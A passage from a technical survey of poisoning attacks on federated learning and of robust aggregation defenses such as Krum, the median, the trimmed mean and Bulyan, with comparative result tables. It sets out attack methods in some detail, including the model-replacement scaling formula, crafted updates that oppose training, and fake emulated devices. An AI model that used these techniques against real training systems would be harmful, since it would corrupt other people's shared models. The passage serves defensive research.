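The guarantee covers every vector a Byzantine minority could send, while the Gaussian test draws from a single distribution that is easy to defend against. Averaging fails this test, which is enough to rule it out. But passing is weak evidence that a rule is robust, because rules without a guarantee also passed.

Multi-Krum performed best, but the version its designers tested had no proof of robustness. In March they had sketched a proof for a version that recalculates the scores after each selection, and left open whether scoring once would be enough. In 2026, *Byzantine Machine Learning* gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

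The theoretical argument for 1−p Krum applies only in the long run. Its designers suggest setting p to 1/t in round t, and note that a convergence proof similar to Krum's then applies, because the probability of choosing Krum tends to one. With this setting, the server always averages in the first round and does so about seven times in the first 500. Averaging does not exclude the random vectors, yet the rule did about as well as Krum.

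Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, repeated both kinds of attack and gave the Gaussian one its name. Six of 20 workers sent either Gaussian vectors with a standard deviation of 200 or the negative sum of all honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. The comparison included two further rules. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, and need not be one of them. "Mean around median" averages, for each parameter, the n − f values nearest the median. These are the results on MNIST, averaged over ten runs:

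| Rule | Gaussian attack | Omniscient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Fails | Fails |
| Medoid | Works, among the slowest | Fails |
| Krum | Works, among the slowest | Slower, but reaches the same accuracy |
| Multi-Krum | Slightly slower than without attackers | Slightly behind mean around median |
| Median | Slightly slower than without attackers | Reaches a bad solution |
| Geometric median | As without attackers | Reaches a bad solution |
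| Mean around median | As without attackers | As without attackers |

The Gaussian attack separated averaging from the other six rules, which differed only slightly from one another. Its ranking was also misleading, because the geometric median did better than Krum under this attack but then failed in a test that Krum withstood. Xie and colleagues attribute the Medoid's success to the weakness of the attack, since the Medoid isn't Byzantine-resilient.

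Coordination accounts for much of the difference between the columns. Six coordinated values move the median three places among the 14 honest ones, always against the direction of training, while six independent random values typically move it about one place, in no consistent direction. The geometric median is also more vulnerable to coordinated vectors. A distant vector pulls on it with the same force regardless of distance, so six aligned vectors pull six times as hard as one. Six random vectors pull only about 2.4 times as hard as one because they are nearly perpendicular to each other.

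Xie and colleagues also found a kind of fault that Krum's guarantee doesn't cover. For each of the first 1,000 parameters, they corrupted the value from one of the 20 workers by flipping a few bits. The errors were spread over all the workers, so every vector contained some. Krum, which has to select a whole vector, got stuck at a bad solution. The median and mean around median handled the errors because they treat each parameter separately.

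Krum and the median had both passed the Gaussian test, but from 2018 onwards researchers published crafted attacks that defeated them by hiding harmful vectors within the usual spread of honest ones.

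## Random weights compared with poisoned training data, 2022

The early Krum experiments compared random vectors with an attacker who knew the true gradient. A closer comparison is with a malicious device that trains as usual, but on corrupted data. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) tested random weights and corrupted data under the same conditions and found that random weights did more damage. However, the malicious devices also scaled up everything they sent, and the scaling accounts for much of the damage.

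### The three attacks

The researchers used three image datasets, each with ten classes. In Federated EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each client held one writer's digits. The researchers divided Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes) among 500 clients and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) among 100. Each of these clients had images from only some of the classes, so the data were non-IID. For the first two datasets, the researchers trained a small convolutional network. For CIFAR-10, the clients started from a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs.

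Either 30 or 50 clients contributed to each round, and the malicious ones attacked every time. There was 1 attacker among 30 clients (3%), 5 among 30 (17%) or 10 among 50 (20%). They used one of three attacks:

- **Label flipping:** the device shuffles the labels of its training images at random, then trains on them.
- **Out-of-distribution data:** the device trains on images that don't belong to the task, such as pictures from another domain or random noise.
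- **Random weights:** the device skips training and draws each weight uniformly from the range −R to R, with R inferred from the shared model.

### Scaling up to replace the model

One ordinary update among 30 has little influence on the average. To overcome this, the malicious devices used model replacement, a technique that researchers had already used to plant backdoors. Suppose the server adds up the updates of n devices, multiplies the sum by η/n, where η is a learning rate that the server sets, and adds the result to the shared model wₜ. An attacker who wants the next model to be X sends the update

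u = (n/η) · (X − wₜ)

The server's multiplication cancels the factor n/η, which leaves

wₜ₊₁ = X + (η/n) · (sum of the honest updates)

Once training has nearly converged, the honest updates are small and the new model is almost exactly X. Blanchard and colleagues' formula for controlling an average cancels the honest updates exactly, but the attacker has to know those updates. Model replacement requires knowing only n and η, which is still more than the basic random attack requires. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues note that real attackers would have to estimate n by trial and error, though most experiments assume they know it.

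When X consists of random weights, the honest updates are no longer small, because the shared model is far from a good solution. They still don't repair the model, because they are meant to improve the random model the honest devices received, and the attacker has replaced it with another random one by the time the server applies them.

### Damage under averaging

The table gives the accuracy of the shared model, in per cent, when the server used plain averaging.

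| Dataset | Attackers | No attack | Out-of-distribution data | Label flipping | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated EMNIST | 1 of 30 | 96.5 | 40.9 | 15.9 | 9.9 |
| | 5 of 30 | 96.5 | 44.0 | 42.1 | 9.9 |
| | 10 of 50 | 96.2 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| Fashion MNIST | 1 of 30 | 87.1 | 20.4 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| | 5 of 30 | 87.1 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| | 10 of 50 | 86.9 | 46.5 | 43.2 | 9.9 |
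| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 30 | 83.5 | 14.6 | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| | 5 of 30 | 83.5 | 19.2 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| | 10 of 50 | 82.3 | 34.1 | 24.4 | 10.0 |

Random weights did the most damage in every case. The researchers conclude that the model behaved as if it always predicted the most frequent label. But CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST have no most frequent label, because all ten classes have the same number of test images. A model that always predicted the same class would score exactly 10.0% on them, so the scores of 9.9% and 10.1% suggest that the predictions varied a little. The figures do show that the model did no better than guessing.

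With ten classes, accuracy can hardly fall below 10%, which limits how much the attacks' effects can differ. With one attacker on CIFAR-10, label flipping and random weights resulted in accuracies within two percentage points of each other. The gap was widest, at 33 points, when ten devices attacked Fashion MNIST. A device that trains on shuffled labels starts from the shared model, so its update can keep some of what the model learned from honest devices, while random weights keep none of it.

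A single attacker did more harm than five or ten in the two data-poisoning attacks. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues attribute this to the attackers dividing the scaling factor among themselves, but that explanation is incomplete because the shares still add up to n/η. Under the formula above, m attackers replace the shared model with the average of their m models, so five attackers with identical models would do as much harm as one. But random shuffling gives each device different mistakes to learn, and these partly cancel in the average. The random-weights attack loses none of its effect because the average of several random models is still random.

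### Which defenses worked

The next table shows accuracy under random weights when the server used a robust aggregation rule. Each cell lists accuracy on Federated EMNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, in that order. The Bulyan rule combines Multi-Krum with the trimmed mean. The researchers describe it as ranking the updates by distance, discarding 2f of them from the extremes and averaging the rest.

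| Rule | 1 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 / 87.5 / 86.0 | 10.3 / 10.0 / 9.9 | 9.9 / 9.9 / 9.9 |
| Median | 93.6 / 86.5 / 84.9 | 93.5 / 86.1 / 86.6 | 93.4 / 85.5 / 86.4 |
| Krum | 83.1 / 71.5 / 71.8 | 86.5 / 74.5 / 71.6 | 85.4 / 73.4 / 79.9 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping 5 | 93.2 / 83.4 / 81.6 | 92.2 / 83.4 / 81.1 | 91.9 / 82.7 / 81.6 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping 20 | 95.6 / 87.6 / 84.8 | 95.7 / 87.5 / 84.8 | 95.1 / 86.7 / 85.3 |
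| Bulyan, f = 1 | 95.9 / 9.9 / 85.2 | 9.9 / 10.0 / 9.9 | 9.9 / 9.9 / 9.9 |
| Bulyan, f = 5 | 93.7 / 87.4 / 85.0 | 93.7 / 86.9 / 84.1 | 95.1 / 87.4 / 85.1 |

Multi-Krum with 20 updates and Bulyan with f = 5 both almost entirely undid the attack. The median scored a few points lower on the digits. Some CIFAR-10 results exceed the 83.5% that averaging reached without an attack, so differences of two or three points there mean little.

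The failures follow from how many updates each rule discards. Bulyan with f = 1 discards two, which is enough for one attacker but not for five. When five of the 30 clients are attackers, each scales its update by a factor of six (taking η as 1). If three of these updates are among the 28 that Bulyan averages, one round removes about 64% of the old model, and two such rounds remove 87%. With f = 5, Bulyan discards ten updates, which matches the largest number of attackers in the experiment. The paper's text gives this setting as f = 2, but discarding four updates could not have removed five attackers. The trimmed mean also withstood one attacker but not five, presumably because it trimmed too few values. The 9.9% for Bulyan against a single attacker on Fashion MNIST doesn't fit this pattern and may be a failed run or a misprint.

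Poisoned updates that remained did much less harm when they came from training on poisoned data than when they were random weights. With five label-flipping devices, the trimmed mean still reached 87.3%, 83.2% and 73.4% accuracy on the three datasets.

Krum blocked the random weights but was 2 to 16 points less accurate than averaging without an attack. Its accuracy was similar under each attack, which suggests that the loss comes mainly from keeping only one update per round when the data are non-IID.

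### Randomness or scaling

The experiment has no condition in which devices send random weights without scaling them, but a calculation gives a rough estimate of their effect. Suppose 30 devices train a model with 10,000 parameters and η is 1. A typical weight has size 0.2, so the whole parameter vector has length 20. An honest update has length 5, and 29 nearly perpendicular ones together move the model about 0.9. If R is 0.6, a vector of random weights has length 35 and lies about 40 from the current model. The table shows how far one malicious device would move the shared model.

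| What the device sends | Without scaling | Scaled up 30 times |
|---|---|---|
| A random change as long as an honest update | 0.17 | 5 |
| Random weights | 1.3 | 40 |

Scaling multiplies the disturbance by 30 in both rows. Sending random weights, rather than a random change as long as an honest one, multiplies it by another eight. Without scaling, random weights would still disturb the model more than the honest step does, but only by about 7% of the model's length, and honest devices could repair some of the damage in later rounds. More attackers would then do more damage, with five among 30 moving the model by about 4.2, whereas the researchers found the opposite pattern for scaled data poisoning.

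The results under the median partly separate the effect of randomness from the effect of size, because making an extreme value larger doesn't move the median any further. Under the median, random weights left the model more accurate than label flipping did in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and attacker share, and in the other two the difference was at most 0.3 points. With five attackers, accuracy on the three datasets was 93.5%, 86.1% and 86.6% under random weights, compared with 91.6%, 84.7% and 80.9% under label flipping. The ranking under averaging therefore seems to reflect the size of the random updates more than their randomness.

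Free-riders can use the same kind of random draw at a modest size. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, tested one free-rider among 100 clients learning to recognise handwritten digits. With R = 0.001, the spread of its values was almost indistinguishable from that of honest updates after about ten rounds. At that size, the vector it adds to the average is only about 1% as long as one honest update. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues write that free-riders' random updates have the same effect as Byzantine attacks, but this can be true only if the updates are large. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) still tests detectors against this draw. It assumes that free-riders want a good model and so have no reason to scale up their updates.

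### Later work on data poisoning

Scaling also makes the survey's data poisoning stronger than the usual kind. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, define label poisoning as training on wrong labels while otherwise following the protocol. This rules out scaling and so bounds the harm each device can do. They prove that averaging has a smaller worst-case error than leading robust rules when honest devices' data differ enough. Robust rules discard unusual but honest updates, and the poisoned updates are too mild to justify that loss. In the survey, by contrast, averaging was the worst rule against label flipping.

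In recent experiments, the effect of label flipping depended heavily on the setup. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), malicious devices relabelled circles as donuts. Even with 64% of all training circles relabelled, the averaged model mistook only 12.6% of test circles for donuts, and its overall accuracy was 96.5%. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) reports much more damage at a poisoning level of 20%. With averaging, final accuracy had a mean of 72.8% and a standard deviation of 32.8 points over five runs, so some runs must have been far less accurate than others. The 2022 tables give means without a measure of spread.

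The effect of label flipping also depends on which wrong labels are used. *FedGreed* (2025) and *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) both test defenses against label flipping and Gaussian noise. In both, malicious devices reverse the order of the labels, so that with ten classes 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. The malicious devices therefore all learn the same mistakes, which should reinforce one another, whereas mistakes from randomly shuffled labels cancel out.

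Theoretical work supports the view that direct control over updates is more dangerous than control over data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model performs on new data when f of n devices misbehave. They measured stability, meaning how much the model's error can change when one honest training example changes. For convex problems under a strong robust rule, data poisoning worsens stability in proportion to f/(n − f), while arbitrary updates can worsen it by at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)). With 14 malicious devices out of 30, these expressions are about 0.9 and 2.6, ignoring constant factors.

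The proof of the larger bound requires at least a third of the devices to be malicious, but at most a fifth were in the 2022 experiment. It also assumes that the attackers see every message and react when a single honest example changes. Devices that send random weights do neither, so the theorem supports the ranking of the two kinds of access but not the ranking of random weights above label flipping.

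Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object to scaling itself because they found that it noticeably lowers accuracy, and they argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden would never use it. They also criticise experiments that put a fixed number of attackers in every round, and recommend making 1–10% of all clients malicious and selecting clients at random. If 1% of the 500 Fashion MNIST clients were malicious and the server chose 30 per round, at least one attacker would take part in only about 27% of rounds, which would give honest devices some time to repair the model between attacks.

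Averaging is still worth testing because only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer a robust rule such as Krum. Their test framework includes both noise and label flipping without scaling, which is close to the comparison missing from the 2022 study, but they published detailed results only for backdoors.

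## Random against crafted updates under robust rules, 2020

In the 2022 survey, random weights did much of their damage because they were so large. At the USENIX Security conference in 2020, Fang and colleagues, from Iowa State University and Duke University, had presented tests of random updates that a server couldn't reject for their size, because the attacker drew them from the same distribution as the honest ones. These updates did almost no harm under Krum, the trimmed mean or the median. Updates crafted to oppose the training were very harmful, in one case raising the error rate from 11% to 75%.

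### What the crafted attack aims at

The attack is untargeted. In each round the attacker works out which way every parameter of the shared model would move if all devices were honest, and tries to push it the other way. Let w be the shared model the server would compute without the attack and w′ the one it computes under attack. The list s contains +1 for each parameter that would have risen and −1 for each that would have fallen. The attacker tries to make

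s · (w − w′)

as large as the aggregation rule allows. Suppose a parameter stands at 0.5 and would rise to 0.6. An attack that brings it to 0.4 adds 0.2 to the total. An attack that brings it to 0.8 subtracts 0.2, although the parameter ends up equally far from where it should be.

Fang and colleagues consider an attacker with full knowledge and one with partial knowledge. The full-knowledge attacker sees the data and the honest update on every device. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely realistic and use it to estimate the most harm the attack could do. The partial-knowledge attacker sees only the devices it controls and has to estimate the rest from them.

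The estimates don't need to be very accurate. In a test on handwritten digits with 100 devices, a fifth of them malicious, the attacker with partial knowledge predicted the direction correctly for 76% of the parameters, compared with 50% for random guessing. If each wrong guess set the attack back as much as a right one advanced it, the attacker would keep 76 − 24 = 52% of the push available with full knowledge. With 50 devices, the share of correct predictions was 72%, so more devices help this attacker.

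In the main tests, the attacker also knows which rule the server uses. The server is given the number of malicious devices and uses it to configure Krum and the trimmed mean.

### The Gaussian comparison attack

The random baseline is the fitted variant, which fits its Gaussians to the honest updates of all 100 devices. It therefore uses as much information about those updates as the attack with full knowledge does. The attacker with partial knowledge sees only 20 devices, so if it still does more damage than the baseline, the reason can't be better information about the honest updates. Its advantages over the baseline are that it knows the aggregation rule and its devices act together.

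### Error rates under the three rules

The researchers used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two medical datasets. CH-MNIST contains 5,000 tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer, in eight classes, and the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset describes cells from 569 cases, with 30 measurements per case. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a small neural network on MNIST, and only neural networks on the other datasets.

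All 100 devices, 20 of them malicious, took part in every round. The data were moderately non-IID. For MNIST, the researchers split the devices into ten groups, one per digit, and sent each image to its digit's group with probability 0.5. Each device took one training step per round, for 500 rounds with logistic regression and 2,000 with the neural networks. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over 50 runs. Label flipping here means reversing the order of the labels.

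| Dataset and model | Rule | No attack | Fitted Gaussian | Label flipping | Crafted, partial knowledge | Crafted, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Krum | 14 | 13 | 13 | 72 | 80 |
| | Trimmed mean | 12 | 11 | 13 | 23 | 52 |
| | Median | 13 | 13 | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| MNIST, neural network | Krum | 11 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| | Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
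| | Median | 6 | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 16 | 16 | 16 | 90 | 91 |
| | Trimmed mean | 10 | 10 | 12 | 26 | 28 |
| | Median | 9 | 12 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| CH-MNIST | Krum | 29 | 30 | 43 | 73 | 81 |
| | Trimmed mean | 17 | 25 | 37 | 69 | 69 |
| | Median | 17 | 20 | 17 | 57 | 63 |
| Breast cancer | Krum | 3 | 4 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| | Trimmed mean | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| | Median | 3 | 3 | 4 | 17 | 18 |

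Averaged over the 15 rows, the Gaussian attack raised the error rate by one percentage point and label flipping raised it by about four. The crafted attack raised it by 30 points with partial knowledge and 36 with full knowledge, and it beat both baselines in every row. The margin was narrowest for breast cancer under Krum, where label flipping came within three points, or about three of the 114 test cases.

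In 12 rows the Gaussian attack changed the error rate by no more than one percentage point. The largest exception is the trimmed mean on CH-MNIST, where the error rose from 17% to 25%. Fang and colleagues don't explain this. Training on CH-MNIST may have been more fragile, since every attack except label flipping under the median did more harm there than on MNIST under the same rule.

On CH-MNIST, using Krum instead of plain averaging raised the error rate from 9% to 29% without any attack, a larger increase than the Gaussian attack caused in any experiment. The crafted attack also affected Krum the most, and on Fashion-MNIST it left the model no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that Krum is more vulnerable to this attack because it adopts a single device's model, while the other two rules draw on many.

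They also tried a more elaborate form of data poisoning on a sample of 6,000 MNIST images. Producing 240 poisoned examples took ten days on a graphics processor. These examples raised the error of a centrally trained model from 10% to 16%, but they raised it by at most two percentage points under the three robust rules.

### Why direction matters

The crafted attack uses more extreme updates than the Gaussian one, its malicious devices coordinate, and they push the shared model in the opposite direction to training. An additional experiment by Fang and colleagues, with logistic regression on MNIST, helps to separate these differences. The attacker's goal was instead to move the model as far as possible, in any direction, from where it would have been without the attack.

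| Rule | No attack | Largest shift in any direction | Largest shift against the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14 | 87 | 80 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 10 | 52 |
| Median | 13 | 12 | 29 |

Under the trimmed mean and the median, a large coordinated shift did no more harm than the fitted Gaussian noise. The shifts probably changed direction from round to round and so partly cancelled out, whereas updates that opposed the training did so consistently. Under Krum, the direction hardly mattered, because an attacker whose update is selected replaces the entire step.

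The attacker also has to know which aggregation rule the server uses. When an attacker with only partial knowledge prepared its updates for the trimmed mean but the server used Krum, the error rate stayed at 14%, the same as without an attack. Updates prepared for Krum raised the error rate from 12% to 15% under the trimmed mean and from 13% to 18% under the median. An attacker who guesses the wrong rule may do little better than one who sends random numbers.

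### Fitted noise as a stand-in for arbitrary updates

Fang and colleagues included the Gaussian attack to show that random updates "can not effectively attack" robust rules, but their results show this only for noise fitted to honest updates. The theoretical guarantees for these rules cover arbitrary updates, and fitted noise is among the mildest of these because on average it equals the honest update. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes modern attacks as sending updates that look plausible and still bias the result, whereas fitted noise looks plausible but has no bias.

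The Gaussian attack should therefore do little harm under plain averaging too. The 2020 comparison has no results for that case, so it doesn't show whether the robust rules stopped the noise or the noise was harmless anyway. The much wider noise in the 2017 Krum experiments did make averaging fail.

A later study by the same lead author provides indirect evidence. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) tested a defense in which the server draws extra updates from Gaussians fitted to the updates it has received, then applies the trimmed mean or the median to the whole set. Without an attack, adding these random updates did not raise the error rate on any of four datasets. On MNIST under the trimmed mean, the error rate was 5% with them and 6% without them, though part of the improvement may come from trimming a smaller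 share of the values.

However, the method failed as a defense. When malicious devices sent wide noise, the server fitted its Gaussians to that noise as well, and the error rate under the trimmed mean rose to 91%. The 2020 baseline is mild only because it is fitted to honest values.

The same study tested zero-mean noise with a variance of 200 (a standard deviation of about 14), again with 100 devices, 20 of them malicious. The table shows error rates on MNIST in per cent. The crafted attack is the 2020 attack with full knowledge. The Krum row uses the version aimed at Krum, and the other rows use the version aimed at the trimmed mean and median.

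| Data | Rule | No attack | Wide zero-mean noise | Crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately non-IID | Averaging | 5 | 90 | 32 |
| | Krum | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| | Trimmed mean | 6 | 6 | 27 |
| | Median | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| Four digits per device | Averaging | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| | Trimmed mean | 8 | 8 | 42 |
| | Median | 7 | 33 | 58 |

Wide noise confirms the 2020 result for Krum and the trimmed mean, but not for the median. Under the median, the error rate tripled in the main test and rose to 33% when each device held only four of the ten digits. Random values move the median only a few places in sorted order, but this matters more when the honest values are far apart. The fitted Gaussian showed no effect on the median on MNIST, so it understated what random numbers can do to that rule.

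Under averaging, wide noise did far more damage than the crafted updates in the main test, but less than they did when each device held only four digits. Noise of the same size led to an error rate of 90% in the first case and 9% in the second, and it's hard to see why. On Fashion-MNIST, with the same network and learning rate as the main test, the error rate was 21%. Averaging under heavy noise may be so unstable that small differences determine whether training collapses.

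Random updates thus tend to fail under robust rules for one of two reasons. Fitted noise gets through but has little effect, while wide noise has a large effect where it gets through but is easy to exclude. *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (2022) reports the second outcome for zero-mean noise added to trained updates. The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all neutralised the noise because it changed the updates' size. FoolsGold, a defense that looks for suspiciously similar updates, did badly because the noise made the malicious devices look more diverse than the honest ones.

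### From threat to yardstick

In 2017 the random attack was one of the threats that a new aggregation rule was supposed to withstand. Fang and colleagues used it as a control to show how much damage malicious devices do when they don't choose their updates deliberately, and a new attack now had to do more damage than that. *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (2021) repeats their reason for including the Gaussian attack almost word for word, although its malicious devices add the noise to a trained model instead of drawing the whole model at random. It also compares its new attack with the crafted attacks of 2020, which had become baselines too within about a year.

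Researchers who design defenses were slower to move beyond simple attacks. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defenses and found that about 40% relied on simple attacks such as random Gaussian updates or label flipping. They recommend testing each defense against attacks tailored to it.

One large benchmark seems to contradict the view that the random attack is weak. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defenses. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across the defenses was 71.2% without an attack, 50.3% under zero-mean Gaussian updates and 50.5% under the 2020 crafted attack. On MNIST, the Gaussian attack was weaker than the crafted one, leaving average accuracy at 66.5% rather than 60.9%.

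These averages don't measure the same thing as the 2020 comparison, because the noise was not fitted to honest updates and many of the defenses could not reliably exclude large outliers. Zhang and colleagues note that Krum and the median handle such noise well. They describe the Krum version of the crafted attack. If they used that version throughout, it was not designed to defeat most of the defenses they tested. The benchmark shows that a random attack can expose a poor defense, even though it reveals little about a good one.

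### Screening updates with validation data

Fang and colleagues also tested defenses against their own attack. These give the server a small validation set, in this case 100 labelled images. For each device, the server computes one shared model with the device's update and another without it, then compares the two on the validation set. It discards as many of the most harmful updates as there are malicious devices, then applies its usual rule to the rest.

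The first version measures harm by the error rate, and the second by the loss, the continuous quantity that training reduces. The third discards every update that either of the first two would discard. The table gives error rates in per cent for logistic regression on MNIST when the attacker has partial knowledge.

| Rule and attack | No screening | By error rate | By loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
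| Krum, attack aimed at Krum | 72 | 62 | 58 | 48 |
| Trimmed mean, attack aimed at trimmed mean | 23 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Median, attack aimed at trimmed mean | 19 | 25 | 13 | 14 |
| Median, attack aimed at Krum | 17 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

Screening by loss completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean, but Krum's error rate remained far above its normal 14%. In the last row, every form of screening made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to the removal of honest updates. Screening by error rate was probably less effective because the error rate on 100 images can change only in steps of one percentage point, and including or excluding one device in 100 will often not change it at all.

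The screening also makes the model slower to adapt to new kinds of data, since an update that reflects them may look harmful on the old validation set. And the server needs suitable data of its own. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues later objected that a server can hardly know how its clients' data are distributed, and that holding such data may conflict with the privacy federated learning is meant to provide.

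Robust rules help a great deal when the server has clean data. FLTrust, a later defense, weights each update by its similarity to one that the server computes from a small clean dataset. Across the model-poisoning attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran on MNIST, its accuracy averaged 92.0%, compared with 72.5% for the median, 62.4% for plain averaging, 59.1% for the trimmed mean and 58.4% for Krum.

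### Later findings about the rules

Krum has performed worst in later work, even without attackers. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) measured 46.9% accuracy for Krum on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, 84.2% for the median, and 86.6% for both averaging and the trimmed mean. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that Bulyan uses Krum to select updates and so inherits Krum's sensitivity to non-IID data. Fang and colleagues had already found that their attack on Krum raised Bulyan's error rate from 14% to 36%.

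The trimmed mean and the median may be easier to repair. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues had the server pick the update farthest from the extreme values, add enough copies of it to enlarge the set by half, and apply either rule. On MNIST, this reduced the error rate under the crafted attack from 27% to 5% for the trimmed mean and from 23% to 5% for the median. They assume the attacker can't see the copies, but their attacker knows every client's update. An attacker who also knew the selection method could work out which update the server would copy.

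All three rules are still used for comparison. *PoCQ* (2026) compares a new defense with them and runs Krum and the trimmed mean with the true number of malicious devices as an input, as Fang and colleagues did.

Shejwalkar and colleagues dispute that model poisoning is a serious threat in practice. To control a quarter of the roughly one billion installations of Google's Gboard keyboard, an attacker would need 250 million phones. In most of their tests with 1% of devices malicious, poisoning lowered accuracy under robust rules by less than one percentage point. Khan and colleagues simulated a system with about 342,000 Stack Overflow users and found that a crafted attack had no effect even on plain averaging.

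The 2020 results are consistent with these findings, since the crafted attacks became effective only once the malicious share exceeded 10% to 15%. The disagreement is about whether an attacker can reach that share. Fang and colleagues argue that an attacker can, by adding many fake devices.

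## Random updates from fake devices, 2022

Fang and colleagues considered fake devices that hold no real user's data, but their crafted attack depends on knowing or estimating what honest devices send. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022), a workshop paper, tested what fake devices can do without that knowledge. Random noise from ten fake devices ruined a model trained with plain averaging, but even a hundred did little harm under the median or the trimmed mean. Fake updates that steadily pushed the model towards one bad model did serious damage under both rules.

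### What a fake device knows

The attacker runs the app in Android emulators, programs that imitate phones. One ordinary computer can run many of them. The attacker sees the shared models that the server sends to the emulated phones, but it doesn't see updates from honest devices or know the aggregation rule or the server's global learning rate.

This rules out the fitted variant and makes zero-mean noise the natural baseline. The proposed attack has the same information as this baseline, so any extra damage must come from how it uses the models it receives.

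Cao and Gong compared three attacks, each of which multiplies its update by a scaling factor of one million:

- **Random attack:** the fake devices send Gaussian noise with mean zero and, before scaling, a standard deviation of 1.
- **History attack:** the fake devices compare the last two shared models and send the most recent step in reverse.
- **MPAF:** the attacker picks a model with poor accuracy, and in every round the fake devices push the shared model towards it.

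The history attack is a simple imitation of the 2020 crafted attack. It uses the model's last change to predict which way honest devices will move it next, but a successful attack reverses that change and makes the next prediction wrong. Suppose honest training would raise a parameter by 0.1 per round and the fake devices can shift the result by 0.15 either way. In the first round they push down, and the parameter falls by 0.05. In the second they push up to reverse that fall, and the parameter rises by 0.25. After two rounds it has gained 0.2, the same as without an attack.

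The poor model in MPAF can be an untrained one with random parameters. The attacker draws these parameters once and uses them in every round. Devices that send random weights, as in the 2022 survey, also pull the global model towards a random model, but they draw new weights each round.

### Results without a cap

The system had 1,000 honest devices. Besides MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the researchers used Purchase, a set of 197,324 shopping records that the model sorts into 100 types of customer. By default, the number of fake devices was 10% of the number of honest ones, or about 9% of all devices. The highest number tested was 25% of the number of honest ones. Every device took part in every round, for 200 rounds on the image datasets and 500 on Purchase. The server was given the number of fake devices and set the trimmed mean accordingly. Results are averages over 20 runs.

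| Attack | Averaging, 10 fake devices | Trimmed mean on Purchase, 100 fake devices |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No better than guessing | Accuracy falls by at most 4% |
| History | No better than guessing | Accuracy falls by at most 4% |
| MPAF | No better than guessing | Accuracy falls by 32% |

With 250 fake devices, MPAF lowered accuracy on Purchase by 49%. The median and the image datasets gave the same ranking.

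The size of the noise explains the result under averaging. On the image datasets, where the global learning rate was 0.01, independent noise from ten fake devices would move every parameter by about 31 in a typical round. A change that large would ruin any trained model, so the comparison under averaging can't distinguish between the attacks.

Cao and Gong didn't test Krum or Multi-Krum, which reject whole updates. *Fake or Compromised?* later ran MPAF on CIFAR-10 with 112 fake devices and 1,000 honest ones. Accuracy fell by 27 percentage points under the median and 40 under the trimmed mean, but by 1.3 under Multi-Krum. These figures compare the highest accuracy reached during training, so the final models may have been worse.

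### Why trimming stops the noise but not the pull

Suppose that, for a single parameter, the 1,000 honest values follow a bell curve with spread σ and the 100 fake values lie far outside it. The trimmed mean discards the 100 highest and 100 lowest values, which removes every fake value under both the random attack and MPAF. The damage depends on which honest values it also discards.

If each fake device draws its own noise, about half of the 100 fake values lie at each end. The rule then also discards about 50 honest values from each end, so the average hardly moves. A typical imbalance, such as 55 fake values above and 45 below, shifts it by about 0.018σ. Under MPAF, all 100 fake values lie at the same end, so the rule discards no honest values there and 100 at the other end, which shifts the average by about 0.195σ.

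In the earlier example, honest updates had a scatter of 9.4 around a step of length 1. With that scatter, the noise produces a shift of length about 0.17 over all parameters, while MPAF produces one of about 1.8, which is longer than the honest step. MPAF's shift also has much the same direction in the next round.

This also explains why the scaling factor hardly matters under a robust rule once it is reasonably large. On all three datasets, MPAF did more damage as the factor rose, but the effect levelled off at a factor of about 1 because the fake values were already outside the honest range. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the learning rate.

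The formula for the random attack doesn't specify whether each fake device draws its own noise or all of them send the same vector. If they all send the same vector, the shift in a single round would be as large as under MPAF, but in a new random direction each round. Cao and Gong suspect that changes in direction make both simple attacks fail, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

### Capping the length of updates

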